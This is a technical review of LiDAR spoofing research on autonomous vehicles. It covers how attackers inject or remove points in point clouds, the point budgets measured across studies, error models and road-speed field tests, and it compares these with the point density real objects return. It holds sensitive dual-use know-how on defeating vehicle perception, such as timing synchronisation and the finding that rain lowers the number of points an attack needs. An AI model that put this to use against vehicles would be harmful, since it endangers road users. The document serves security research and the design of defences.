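# LiDAR spoofing: how many false points an attacker can inject, and how sensor point density limits defences

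## How a LiDAR builds a point cloud and how false points enter it

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor on a vehicle sends out short infrared pulses in many directions, times their reflections and combines the resulting distances into a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, called a point cloud. Almost all recent robotaxi services rely on these sensors, and ordinary cars now carry them too. Gasgoo's trade-press report *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million installations in Chinese passenger cars in the first four months of 2026.

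LiDAR spoofing means sending laser light into a sensor so that it reports false distances. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2015 and have since used it to make driving software detect nonexistent cars and miss pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), a paper on a spoofing-resistant sensor chip, still describes most commercially available LiDARs as fundamentally vulnerable. What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on how many points they control in one scan and how many points a real object would return, both of which follow from how the sensor works.

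### From a pulse of light to a frame

Most LiDARs today use direct time of flight, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a measurement study of nine sensors. The sensor emits a pulse, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into a distance. Hesai's *Pandar128E3X 128-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2023) gives the formula:

d = c × t / 2

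Here d is the distance, c the speed of light and t the delay. We divide by two because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so each nanosecond of delay adds about 15 centimetres of distance. A reflection from a car 15 metres away arrives after about 100 nanoseconds. If other light reaches the detector 20 nanoseconds later and the sensor times that light instead, the car's surface appears about three metres further away.

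Each such measurement in one direction is called a firing. The sensor gets the distance from the delay and the direction from where it was pointing when it fired. In a spinning LiDAR, a vertical stack of lasers and detectors turns around an upright axis. Each pair of laser and detector forms a channel, fixed at its own vertical angle, so it traces one line around the scene. The horizontal angle is called the azimuth. The stack typically turns ten times a second, and each full turn produces one frame. Some newer sensors steer the beam with a tiny mirror or light up the whole scene at once, but they also build point clouds by emitting light and timing its return.

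According to Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual*, the 32-channel sensor takes about 55 microseconds to fire all its lasers once. At ten turns a second, it rotates 0.2° in that time, which gives roughly 1,800 azimuth steps in a full circle and nearly 58,000 firings in a frame. At twenty turns a second, the step grows to 0.4° and each frame contains half as many firings.

Other sensors produce far fewer or far more points. The VLP-16, used in most published spoofing experiments, has 16 channels spaced 2° apart (Velodyne, 2015). A later Velodyne data sheet, *Real-Time Lidar Sensor*, lists its output as about 300,000 points a second, or 30,000 a frame at ten frames a second. Hesai's 128-channel sensor can deliver up to 345,600 points a frame at the same rate, more than eleven times as many. Far fewer laser pulses also hit a distant object than a near one, because the pulses spread out from the sensor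 at fixed angles.

*Shadow-Catcher* (2020), a paper on detecting false objects in LiDAR data, describes each point as three coordinates and a reflection value, which records the strength of the returning light. None of these values identifies the source of that light.

### One return per firing

A single pulse can produce several reflections because the beam widens as it travels. Part of it may hit the edge of a signpost while the rest continues to the wall behind, so the detector registers more than one peak. Manufacturers rarely design sensors to keep the full waveform, which is the whole record of light intensity over time. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that the sensor's signal processor picks out a peak, computes a distance and discards the rest to save storage, bandwidth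 and time.

A setting determines which peak the sensor keeps. Velodyne sensors can keep the strongest return, the last return or both. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings of common spinning sensors from Velodyne, Robosense and LSLidar, and every model listed keeps only the strongest return by default.

Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) explain in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that when a sensor keeps only one return per direction, a false return that it selects replaces the true one. The true point disappears from the cloud and a false one appears on the same ray, nearer or further away. A spoofing attacker therefore mostly moves existing points along their rays rather than adding points to an otherwise intact scene.

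A false return sometimes adds a point instead of replacing a true one. A firing into open sky normally returns nothing, so a false return there adds a point. Sato and colleagues generally counted more false points outdoors than indoors, which they attribute to fewer genuine reflections outside. A sensor that reports two returns may also keep the true point alongside the false one if the two are far enough apart (at least a metre on the VLP-32C). Even then, the attacker cannot create points in directions where the sensor never fires, so the sensor's firings limit how many false points can be injected.

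The true reflection still reaches the detector during an attack, even when it leaves no trace in the point cloud. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network to separate real reflections from hostile pulses in the full waveform, and tested it on a production-ready LiDAR they had developed with a major supplier. The network reconstructed 92% of the vehicles that an attack had obscured in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes. Much of the damage therefore occurs when the processor reduces the waveform to one peak. Ordinary sensors discard the full waveform, so most published defences have to work with the point cloud alone.

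### Injection, removal and the role of timing

Spoofing works because the attacker's light enters the sensor through the same opening as the sensor's own reflected light, and in a basic design the detector cannot distinguish the two.

Injection is spoofing meant to make the driving system detect an object that is not there. Researchers usually test it with a false car a few metres ahead. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) places the false car 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, where it could trigger emergency braking at speed or keep the vehicle stopped at a green light. Removal is spoofing meant to make the system miss a real object by moving points away from the object's surface. Hau and colleagues studied points moved behind the object, while Cao and colleagues exploited how sensors and driving software discard points very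 close to the sensor as unreliable.

Hau and colleagues consider removing real objects more dangerous than adding false ones, since a false object may only make a car stop, whereas a missed one can lead to a fatal collision. That seems right in general, though hard braking in fast traffic can also injure people. Removal also requires less precision, because the attacker can move a pedestrian's points almost anywhere else, while a false car must look enough like a car to be mistaken for one.

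To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to make their light arrive at a specific moment after the sensor fires, which generally requires predicting when the sensor will fire. Sato and colleagues call these attacks synchronised. Older sensors fire in a fixed sequence, which makes prediction possible.

Attacks that do not predict the timing are cruder. In the 2015 demonstration, the attacker relayed the sensor's own pulses back to it. A relayed pulse must first travel to the attacker's position, so the false points could never appear closer than the attacker. A later type of attack floods the sensor with pulses, producing false returns at effectively random distances. This can destroy the shape of a real object, but the attacker cannot use it to draw a particular false one. Many newer sensors vary their firing times or mark their pulses. Both measures interfere with prediction,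 but neither has reliably stopped flooding.

Any description of what an attacker controls therefore has to include where the false points can go, because their number alone can be misleading. A thousand false points could form the surface of a car if the attacker can choose their distances, but not if the distances are random, although random points might well hide a real car.

### How points become detected objects

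The software that plans a vehicle's path usually works from the output of a 3D object detector rather than from raw points. The detector is a neural network that takes in the point cloud and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, an orientation, a label such as "car" and a confidence score.

Sun and colleagues tested three detector designs. The first flattens the point cloud into a top-down map and applies image-recognition methods. Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, works this way. The second divides space into small cells, or voxels, and computes a summary of the points in each. PointPillars, a detector used in the open-source driving platform Autoware, is a variant whose cells are vertical columns. The third, used by PointRCNN, works on the points directly. It proposes regions that may contain an object, then refines a box around each.

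All of these detectors produce many doubtful candidates, so the software drops every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also discards more real objects. An attacker's false object must score at least as high as the threshold to be kept.

Researchers test a detector on scenes in which people have marked the true boxes. *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception by Guesmi and Shafique (2024), defines a detection as positive only if its score passes one threshold and its overlap with the true box passes another. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. KITTI, a widely used collection of recorded driving scenes, requires an overlap of more than 70% for cars.

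The standard measure of an attack builds on this. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack has the intended effect on the detector. For injection, Sun and colleagues define it as follows:

attack success rate = number of successful attacks / number of point clouds tested

They count an attack as successful when the detector reports a vehicle at the target location with a score above the detector's default threshold. If that happens in 80 of 100 point clouds, the success rate is 80%. An attack meant to remove a real object succeeds when the detector no longer finds that object. Hau and colleagues measure this effect by recall, the share of real objects that the detector still finds.

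Reported success rates do not all measure the same thing. Cao and colleagues report a 92.7% success rate on a slowly moving car, where success meant removing 90% of the points on an obstacle. That figure describes the sensor's output, not whether a detector then misses the obstacle. How the points got into the data also matters. Sun and colleagues ran their large-scale tests by inserting false points into recorded KITTI scenes, within limits based on what their equipment could achieve, and did only preliminary experiments with false objects produced by a real laser.

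Attack success rate measures only how often the detector was wrong, and fooling the detector does not necessarily endanger anyone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, that an error has to survive several further stages before it changes how the vehicle moves. The system may combine the LiDAR data with camera images, and its tracking software may ignore an object that appears in a single frame.

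### The gap on which defences were built

Sun and colleagues report that in KITTI's point clouds, a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15° of azimuth. Early published attacks injected only 10 false points, then 60, and then 200, the most that Sun and colleagues could produce reliably, all within an azimuth range of 10°.

Even 60 points could be enough to make a detector report a car. Detectors have to recognise vehicles that are far away or half hidden behind others, and such vehicles return few points. The detectors did not account for the fact that a car directly in front, with nothing in the way, should return many more.

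That oversight suggested a defence. A real car is solid and stops the laser pulses that hit it. If a false car is made of only 200 points, most of the pulses in its area pass through it and return from the road or buildings behind. Software can look for that contradiction without knowing anything about the attacker's equipment, as long as the attacker cannot inject enough points to fill the gaps.

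But neither number is fixed. The 2,000 points come from KITTI's 64-channel sensor, while Sun and colleagues measured their 200 on the 16-channel VLP-16, which would return considerably fewer points from the same car. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16. The question is how much protection remains when the attacker can inject more points, the object returns fewer, or both.

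## What an attacker's point budget is and how large it has been measured

An attacker's point budget is the largest number of points the attacker can control in one frame, together with the limits on where those points can go. Most published figures come from tests with a stationary sensor a few metres from the laser. The few injection counts from moving targets are much lower.

### The parts of a budget

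Researchers usually quote a point count, which can mean either the most false points they saw in a frame or the number that appeared reliably. The two differ because the attacker's laser lights up only a patch of the sensor. The light is weaker near the edge of that patch, so false points there appear in some frames but not others.

An attacker's budget is also limited in angle, because a spinning LiDAR accepts light only from roughly the direction it is facing. A laser in one place can therefore affect only a sector of the scene. An attacker confined to 8° cannot cover a nearby car that spans 15°, no matter how many points fit into those 8°.

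The width of the spoofed sector also limits how many false points an attacker can inject. At ten turns a second, the VLP-16 fires each of its 16 channels once every 0.2°, which makes 80 firings per degree of azimuth, so a 10° sector can hold at most 800 false points. An attacker who injects 200 points into that sector controls 200 of the 800 firings, or a quarter.

The other parts of a budget describe how well the attacker controls the points. Placement error within a frame is the gap between where the attacker wants a false point and where it appears. Drift between frames is the unwanted movement of the whole pattern from one frame to the next. Duration is how long the attacker can sustain the effect, which affects whether the tracking software accepts a false object. For flooding attacks, which scatter points at random distances, only the count, width and duration matter much.

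### From ten points to more than six thousand

In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin, Kim and colleagues reported the first false points on a VLP-16. They never saw more than ten, in a line about 2° wide, and suspected that the sensor's narrow receiving angle set the limit. They argued that even a line this narrow could be dangerous, because at 55 metres, roughly the braking distance from 60 miles an hour, 2° covers 1.9 metres, almost the width of a car.

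The 2015 demonstration had produced more points. Sato and colleagues report 200 or more, and Shin and colleagues report a width of about 30°. But it used a different sensor, which accepted light from a wider angle. A point budget therefore applies to a particular attacker's equipment and a particular sensor, and figures from different sensors are not directly comparable.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) reached all 16 channels of the VLP-16 across 8° of azimuth. They could produce about 100 false points, but only about 60, near the centre of the beam, were stable. A year later, Sun and colleagues refined the same equipment and produced 200 stable points within 10°.

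The next large increase in the measured budget came from a removal attack. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues placed a VLP-16 indoors, 2.5 metres from their laser, and gradually widened the attacked sector. The number of removed points rose by 80 per degree up to about 45°, beyond which the attack became less stable. That works out at about 3,600 points removed stably. Sato and colleagues put the study's maximum at just under 4,000.

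This count is not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the attacker only had to bring the points close enough for the system to discard them, without arranging them into a shape. Jin and colleagues (2023) injected up to 4,200 points in a scan, according to *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues.

Sato and colleagues injected between 6,131 and 6,575 points indoors, across about 83°, with the laser 2 to 10 metres from the sensor. Outdoors they reached 7,950 points across about 100°. They attribute these results to more careful optics and electronics. They also arranged the points into recognisable shapes, including text, a car and a person.

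The table shows the series on the VLP-16. The shares in the first three rows are calculated from the sensor's firing pattern, assuming the usual ten rotations per second for the 2019 and 2020 studies.

| Study | Points in a frame | Azimuth width | Share of firings in that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | 10 | 2° | 3% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | about 60 stable | 8° | 9% |
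| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 stable | 10° | 25% |
| Cao and colleagues, *You Can't See Me* (removal) | about 3,600 stable | 45° | nearly 100% |
| Sato and colleagues, indoors at 2 metres | 6,523 | 82.7° | 98.5% |

Between the second row and the last, the count grew about 109-fold. Widening the sector increased it roughly tenfold, and controlling more of the firings within the sector increased it roughly tenfold again. Attackers now control almost all the firings in the sector, so most further growth would have to come from widening it. A VLP-16 makes only about 29,000 firings in a full circle, which limits further growth in the budget on this sensor to a factor of four or five at most.

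### What attackers have done and what researchers assume

Published point counts for the 2019 study differ. Cao and colleagues saw about 100 points and counted 60 as reliable. They also modelled weaker attackers with 20 and 40 points. Sun and colleagues cite 60. Sato and colleagues give 60 in their text but about 20 in a figure comparing the patterns each study had demonstrated. They do not explain the difference, but the lower number may count only the points visible in the 2019 demonstration.

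This confusion arises because some capabilities have been demonstrated with a laser on a real sensor, while others are assumed for a simulated attacker. The 2019 study contains both. Its equipment produced about 100 points, but in one experiment the researchers inserted patterns of 160 computer-generated points into recorded driving data.

The most influential assumption, made by Sun and colleagues, was that an attacker could control at most 200 points. They had produced 200 stable points themselves and noted that the limit came from their hardware. According to Sato and colleagues, this became the standard attacker model in later work, including *Shadow-Catcher* and the object removal study by Hau and colleagues. Other researchers therefore designed defences around the limit of one laboratory's equipment, although the 2019 study had already noted that better equipment could raise the number.

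The standard attacker could also place those 200 points in any pattern chosen beforehand. Sato and colleagues call this chosen pattern injection and point out that earlier researchers had relied on it without measuring it. They demonstrated it on the VLP-16 by injecting shapes of their own, but it was not possible on any of the other six sensors in the same injection tests.

The standard assumption therefore understated how many points an attacker could inject into a VLP-16 and overstated the attacker's control over many other sensors. The understatement matters more for the defences built on that assumption. Sato and colleagues note that their equipment can inject more points, over a wider angle, than the 2,000 points and 15° of a real car directly ahead. An attacker with this equipment can inject a dense car, and so no longer needs the detector to accept a suspiciously sparse one.

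To study collisions, Cao and colleagues simulated a 64-channel sensor and assumed that the attack removed every point in a sector 5° or 10° wide. They had demonstrated removal across a wider sector, 45°, but on a 16-channel sensor at short range. The simulation therefore shows how complete removal would affect a vehicle, but not how often an attacker could achieve it.

### Placement error, drift and duration

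Sato and colleagues found that, on the VLP-16, individual points missed their intended distances by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres between frames. Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance, so these correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

To test detectors, the researchers turned these measurements into a model. Leaving out the terms for newer sensors, it is:

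x′ = x + (e₁ + e₂) × g

Here x is the position the attacker wants, x′ is the position that appears in the point cloud, and g is a unit vector pointing from the sensor towards x. The model draws e₁ separately for each point from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. It draws e₂ once per test case, with a standard deviation of 35 centimetres, and applies it to all the points. Both errors change only a point's distance from the sensor.

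The first error roughens the surface of a false car. The second moves the whole car nearer or further away, which hardly matters in a single frame but could over several. A stationary car that shifts by 35 centimetres in a tenth of a second appears to be moving at about 13 kilometres an hour. The injection tests used separate scenes, so they do not show whether tracking software would detect the jitter.

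The choice of error model affects how dangerous an attack looks. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) assumed errors in the forward, sideways and upward directions, with an average shift of one metre forwards and one metre up. In practice, a spoofed point cannot move sideways or upwards off its laser ray. When Sato and colleagues applied both models to the same detectors, the older one generally produced lower success rates. A defence tested under the older model would therefore have faced a weaker attacker than the one Sato and colleagues measured. Assuming no error at all makes the attacker look too strong. Even the measured values describe one set of equipment, and a better-built system might be more precise.

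Researchers have measured attack duration mainly for removal attacks. Sato and colleagues report that a 2017 attack, which blinded the sensor with continuous light, lasted less than four seconds. Their own flooding attack hid five real cars from a detector for more than ten seconds. Cao and colleagues hid a walking pedestrian for about 17 seconds, until the pedestrian left the attacked sector. By 2025, researchers had sustained a removal attack for more than 100 seconds in a bench test. The later attacks lasted much longer than the few seconds a driver or vehicle has to react, so duration is probably no longer the main limit on removal when the sensor is stationary.

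### Whether distance and daylight shrink the budget

The two most detailed VLP-16 studies disagree about distance and daylight. In outdoor tests, Cao and colleagues removed fewer points as they moved the laser farther away, up to 10 metres. At 5 metres, they also removed fewer points by day than by night, about 1,600 compared with 2,500 according to Sato and colleagues. Cao and colleagues suggested that the laser light weakened with distance and that infrared light from the sun interfered with the sensor. They also attributed many of the limits to the design of their own equipment.

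Sato and colleagues found much smaller effects. Between 2 and 10 metres, their point count fell by 6% indoors (from 6,523 to 6,131) and by 15% outdoors (from 7,705 to 6,514). They suspect that the beam in the earlier study spread too much, and argue that sunlight is far too weak to interfere with a well-directed laser.

Their explanation is plausible, but the counts may not be directly comparable. The earlier group measured only one side of the attacked sector outdoors because they had found the two sides symmetrical indoors. If their outdoor counts cover only that side, the full figures would be about twice as high, and much of the gap between their indoor and outdoor results would disappear. The counts would still fall with distance and differ between day and night.

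Sato and colleagues list the light level in their outdoor daylight test as 70 lux, which is typical of a dim room. Daylight usually measures thousands of lux even under cloud. Unless the figure is a misprint, they did not test the attack in anything like full sunshine, and it remains unclear how well it works in daylight.

Measurements over longer distances show a steep decline. In 2024 Fukunaga and Sugawara, in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, flooded a stationary sensor outdoors from 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres away. They fitted this curve to the number of false points:

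P(r) = 66.7 × e^(−0.063r)

The number of spoofed points in a frame halves with every 11 metres of distance, from about 49 at 5 metres to about 5 at 40 metres. The counts are not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, because they are low partly as a result of the low-powered setup the researchers used to meet their laboratory's safety rules.

Fukunaga and Sugawara attribute the decline to scattering in the air. That seems unlikely, because if clear air halved a laser beam's strength every 11 metres, the sensor could hardly detect anything at its normal range of 100 metres. A likelier cause is that the beam spreads out or partly misses the sensor. The decline in the point budget with distance would then depend mainly on the quality of the attacker's equipment, and a defender could not rely on the same decline against a better-equipped attacker.

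A simulation in the same study shows why the decline still matters. The researchers tested software that builds a map from successive LiDAR frames as the vehicle drives. An attack lasting 5 metres of travel made a downhill road appear to go uphill when they assumed that distance had no effect, but made it appear mostly flat when they applied the measured decline.

### From the bench to the road

A moving vehicle is harder to attack because the laser has to stay on a small sensor whose distance and direction keep changing. Early tests used slow vehicles. Fukunaga and Sugawara injected about 100 random points per frame into a VLP-16 on a small robot, starting from 5 metres away. Their paper gives the robot's speed as 1 metre a second in the introduction but about 0.1 in the description of the experiment. Cao and colleagues attacked a car driving at about 5 kilometres an hour and removed every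 point on a traffic cone 83.6% of the time.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the first tests at ordinary road speeds, reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). They placed their equipment 2 metres from the driving lane on a closed private road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached it from about 110 metres away at 10 to 60 kilometres an hour, with four runs at each speed.

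For injection, they tried to create a false wall at a fixed place on the road ahead. They used a VLP-32C, whose timing is predictable. The averages at 60 kilometres an hour were:

| Distance from the car to the false wall | Points injected | Azimuth width |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
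| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

The count peaked at a dangerous moment. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour as 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a vehicle that first reacted to the wall at that point would have to brake hard. The average count also roughly quadruples between the far edge of the table and the 20-metre mark, a distance of 40 metres that the car covers in 2.4 seconds, or about 24 frames, at that speed. A single figure of "1,000 points at 60 kilometres an hour" therefore describes only part of the approach.

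The fairest comparison is with an earlier bench test of the same sensor model, in which Sato and colleagues injected 9,711 points across 73.2°. The best average on the road was about a tenth of that, mostly because the attacked sector was only 10.4° wide. Density within the sector fell less, from about 133 points per degree to about 98. Some of the narrowing may have been deliberate, since 10.4° at 25 metres already covers about 4.5 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. The road figure shows what the researchers achieved with one false wall and does not set an upper limit.

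It also doesn't show that they could draw a detailed object at speed. The VLP-32C fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Attackers therefore can't control the pattern exactly, though a fake wall needs less precision than a fake car.

Removing points worked better. Sato and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane from a newer sensor, the Livox Horizon. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack removed at least 97% of the pedestrian's points while the car was between 70 and 20 metres away. The share fell to 93% between 20 and 10 metres, and to 87% within 10 metres. Beyond 20 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. Higher speeds did not noticeably weaken the attack.

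The results were less clear on another newer sensor, the Hesai AT128, which marks its own pulses. Under attack at 60 kilometres an hour, the detector missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres and half the time between 20 and 30 metres. But it also missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that closer range without an attack, so the result there is no evidence that the attack had any effect. Beyond 50 metres, the attack clearly had an effect, because the detector found the pedestrian every time without it.

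The researchers also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, though at much lower speeds. At up to 5 kilometres an hour, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres short. At 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. No test combined high speed with a self-driving vehicle, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that an attacker with the point budget measured at high speed could cause a crash at that speed.

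### Rain and the number of points needed

Rain may reduce the number of false points an attacker needs. Capraru and colleagues call this minimum the "attack budget", which is easy to confuse with the point budget, the number of points an attacker can inject. An attack is easier when the attack budget is low or the point budget is high.

Rain scatters and absorbs laser light, and a wet road reflects much of it away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 metres can fall by more than 90%. Real objects also return fewer points. In one example, a car-sized target 13 metres away returned about 100 points in moderate rain and about 50 in very heavy rain. A false car with few points stands out less in such a scene, and Capraru and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-placed points can make several detectors identify a vehicle with high confidence. If so, even the ten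 points reported in 2017 might be enough.

Rain also weakens the attacker's laser and shortens the distance from which an attack can work. Capraru and colleagues estimate this from a standard formula in which the surviving fraction of light, apart from the usual loss with distance, is:

e^(−2 × 0.01 × R^0.6 × z)

R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and z is the distance in metres. The factor of 2 accounts for the sensor's own light crossing the rain twice. At 30 millimetres an hour, about 5% of the light survives a round trip to an object 20 metres away, while about 21% survives a one-way trip. The attacker's light crosses only once, so rain weakens it less than it weakens the genuine reflections. The published estimate applies the factor of 2 to the attacker too, so it may understate the attacker's reach. It still gives a working range of at least 6 metres at every rainfall rate considered.

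This calculation of range does not establish how many points a real laser could control in rain. The claim about 10 to 20 points also depends on each point landing close to its intended position. With so few points, placement error could matter more than the number of points.

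## How point density depends on distance and on the sensor

Whether an attacker can imitate a car with 200 or 6,000 false points depends on how many points a real car would return from the same place. Simple geometry predicts that number well enough to compare sensors, though counts in real traffic differ from the prediction in several ways.

### The formula

Take a flat, upright surface of width w and height h that faces the sensor at range r. From the sensor it spans an angle of about w / r horizontally and h / r vertically, in radians (a radian is about 57.3°). Call the horizontal step between firings Δθ and the vertical step between channels Δφ. The surface then catches about w / (r × Δθ) firings in each row and about h / (r × Δφ) rows, so the number of points N is:

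N ≈ (w / (r × Δθ)) × (h / (r × Δφ)) = w × h / (r² × Δθ × Δφ)

A surface twice as far from the sensor gets a quarter as many points, because it appears half as wide and half as high. Doubling the sensor's number of channels doubles the points on the surface, provided the extra channels spread evenly over the same vertical field of view.

The back of a car is roughly 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, so at 20 metres it spans 5.16° by 4.30°. KITTI's sensor, the 64-channel Velodyne HDL-64E, moves 0.1728° between firings at ten turns a second, and its upper channels are a third of a degree apart, according to Velodyne's manual, *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1*. The car gets an average of 29.8 firings in each of 12.9 rows, or about 385 points. At 10 metres it gets about 1,540, and at 40 metres about 96. The VLP-16, with horizontal steps of 0.2° and vertical steps of 2°, puts only about 55 points on the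 same car at 20 metres.

Bell uses a more exact version in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a thesis on farm robots that find their way between tree trunks and posts. It gives the number of rows or columns separately:

n = 1 + (2 / δ) × arctan(d / 2r)

Here d is the object's height or width, and δ is the sensor's angular step in the same direction. Multiplying rows by columns gives the total number of points. The arctangent only matters at very short range. The added 1 matters when few rows hit the object, because it assumes that the channels line up with the object's edge. On a VLP-16, the car at 20 metres is 2.15 rows high. In practice either two or three rows hit it, so a small dip in the road can change its point count by half.

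### Measured counts in KITTI

For *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau and colleagues counted the points inside the labelled boxes of objects in 7,481 KITTI scenes and averaged the counts by distance. They also counted the points on a 2-metre by 2-metre patch of ground in a single scene without objects. The last column below is the formula's prediction for the back of a car at the middle of each distance range, using a vertical step of a third of a degree throughout.

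| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Ground patch | Car, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 | 1,295 | 24,600 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 | 859 | 2,740 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 | 288 | 985 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 | 196 | 502 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 | 103 | 304 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 42 | 53 | 73 | 203 |
| 35–40 m | 73 | 27 | 37 | 42 | 109 |
| 40–45 m | 51 | 29 | 17 | 28 | 85 |
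| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 68 |

Over the middle of the table, point counts fall roughly with the square of the distance. From the 5–10 metre band to the 20–25 metre band, the midpoint triples, so the counts should fall ninefold. They fall by a factor of 9.8 for cars, 8.3 for cyclists and 7.3 for pedestrians. A car drops to about 200 points, the number the standard attacker is assumed to be able to inject, at 20 to 25 metres, and a pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres.

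Across all distances, a car returns an average of 478 points, a pedestrian 206 and a cyclist 174. These averages depend on how far away the road users in KITTI were, so they are a poor basis for judging an attack at a given distance. A car returns more than four times the car average at 5 to 10 metres and one thirteenth of it at 45 to 50 metres.

### Where the counts depart from the formula

In the nearest range, the formula predicts five times as many points as the researchers counted. One reason is that the prediction assumes a distance of 2.5 metres, and few cars come that close to a sensor on another car's roof. Another is that the HDL-64E's lowest channel points only about 24° below the horizontal. KITTI's sensor was 1.73 metres above the road, so it could not detect road surface closer than about 3.8 metres and would have missed the lower part of a very close car.

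Uneven channel spacing explains much of the gap between the predicted and measured point counts at 5 to 10 metres. The HDL-64E's channels are a third of a degree apart down to 8.33° below the horizontal, and half a degree apart below that. At 7.5 metres, about 29 channels cross the back of a car, compared with 34 if the finer spacing continued. Correcting for this lowers the prediction from 2,740 points to about 2,300. That is close to the measured average of 2,040 and to the 2,000 points that Sun and colleagues gave for a fully visible car at 5 to 8 metres.

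Distant cars return fewer points than predicted, and only about half as many at 45 to 50 metres. Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is probably a large part of the reason, because there is more traffic in the way. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured its effect by driving a car past four roadside sensors, with and without a parked car in between. They define the loss as:

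occlusion ratio = 1 − (points with the obstacle / points without it)

In frames where the parked car partly hid the moving one, the median loss ranged from 52% to 90% of the points, depending on the sensor. Lighting made almost no difference, with median daytime counts staying within 4% of those at night.

Dark surfaces also return fewer points at long range. Velodyne gives the HDL-64E a range of 120 metres for surfaces that reflect about 80% of the light, but 50 metres for pavement, which reflects about 10%.

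Averaging also hides an error in the opposite direction, because many of KITTI's cars are seen from the side, which is more than twice as wide as the back and should return more points. The formula therefore matches the car column fairly well partly because its errors cancel out. Averages over few objects can also mislead. For example, the average number of points per pedestrian rises from 27 at 35–40 metres to 29 at 40–45 metres, which geometry alone cannot explain.

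The published table has no entry for 30 to 35 metres. Scaling from the ranges on either side suggests about 85 to 95 points for a car in that range. The counts beyond the gap fit their stated distances reasonably well, so the researchers probably left out a column rather than mislabelling the later ones.

The ground column follows a different rule, because the sensor sees the road almost edge-on. A patch of road looks narrower with distance, as a car does, but its apparent height shrinks with the square of the distance. For a patch of width w and depth d, and a sensor at height H, the count is roughly:

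N ≈ w × d × H / (r³ × Δθ × Δφ)

Tripling the distance should therefore leave one twenty-seventh of the points, but the measured count falls only sevenfold between 10–15 metres and 35–40 metres. The absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with a flat road. At 37.5 metres, neighbouring scan lines would land more than 4 metres apart, so a 2-metre patch could catch only one of them, or about 18 points, but the table gives 42. A road that rises ahead would return more points, as would grass or a kerb inside the patch. This column comes from only one scene, so it is weak evidence for how densely the HDL-64E covers the ground elsewhere.

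### Why points per second is a poor guide

Manufacturers usually advertise how many points a sensor produces each second. That total covers the whole field of view, while a car at 20 metres fills only a small part of it.

The total also does not reflect the spin rate. The HDL-64E produces about 1.33 million points a second at any spin rate, but its horizontal step grows from 0.0864° at the slowest rate, five turns a second, to 0.3456° at the fastest, twenty. The same car therefore gets four times as many points per frame at the slowest rate as at the fastest.

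Velodyne's specifications list an angular step of 0.09°, which the sensor reaches only near its slowest speed. *Estimation of Looming from LiDAR* (2022) gives that step for KITTI's sensor alongside a rate of ten turns a second, although the step is larger at that rate. Using 0.09° in the formula at that speed would nearly double the expected number of points on a car.

Counting second returns inflates the total too. Velodyne's *Product Guide* (2022) lists 1.3 million points a second for the HDL-64E with one return per firing and 2.2 million with two. The datasheet for a later version, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, lists the higher number first. Velodyne's *Puck* (2019), the VLP-16 datasheet, also lists the two-return rate first, at 600,000 points a second. A second return adds little on a car door, because a pulse that lands entirely on the door can't reach anything behind it.

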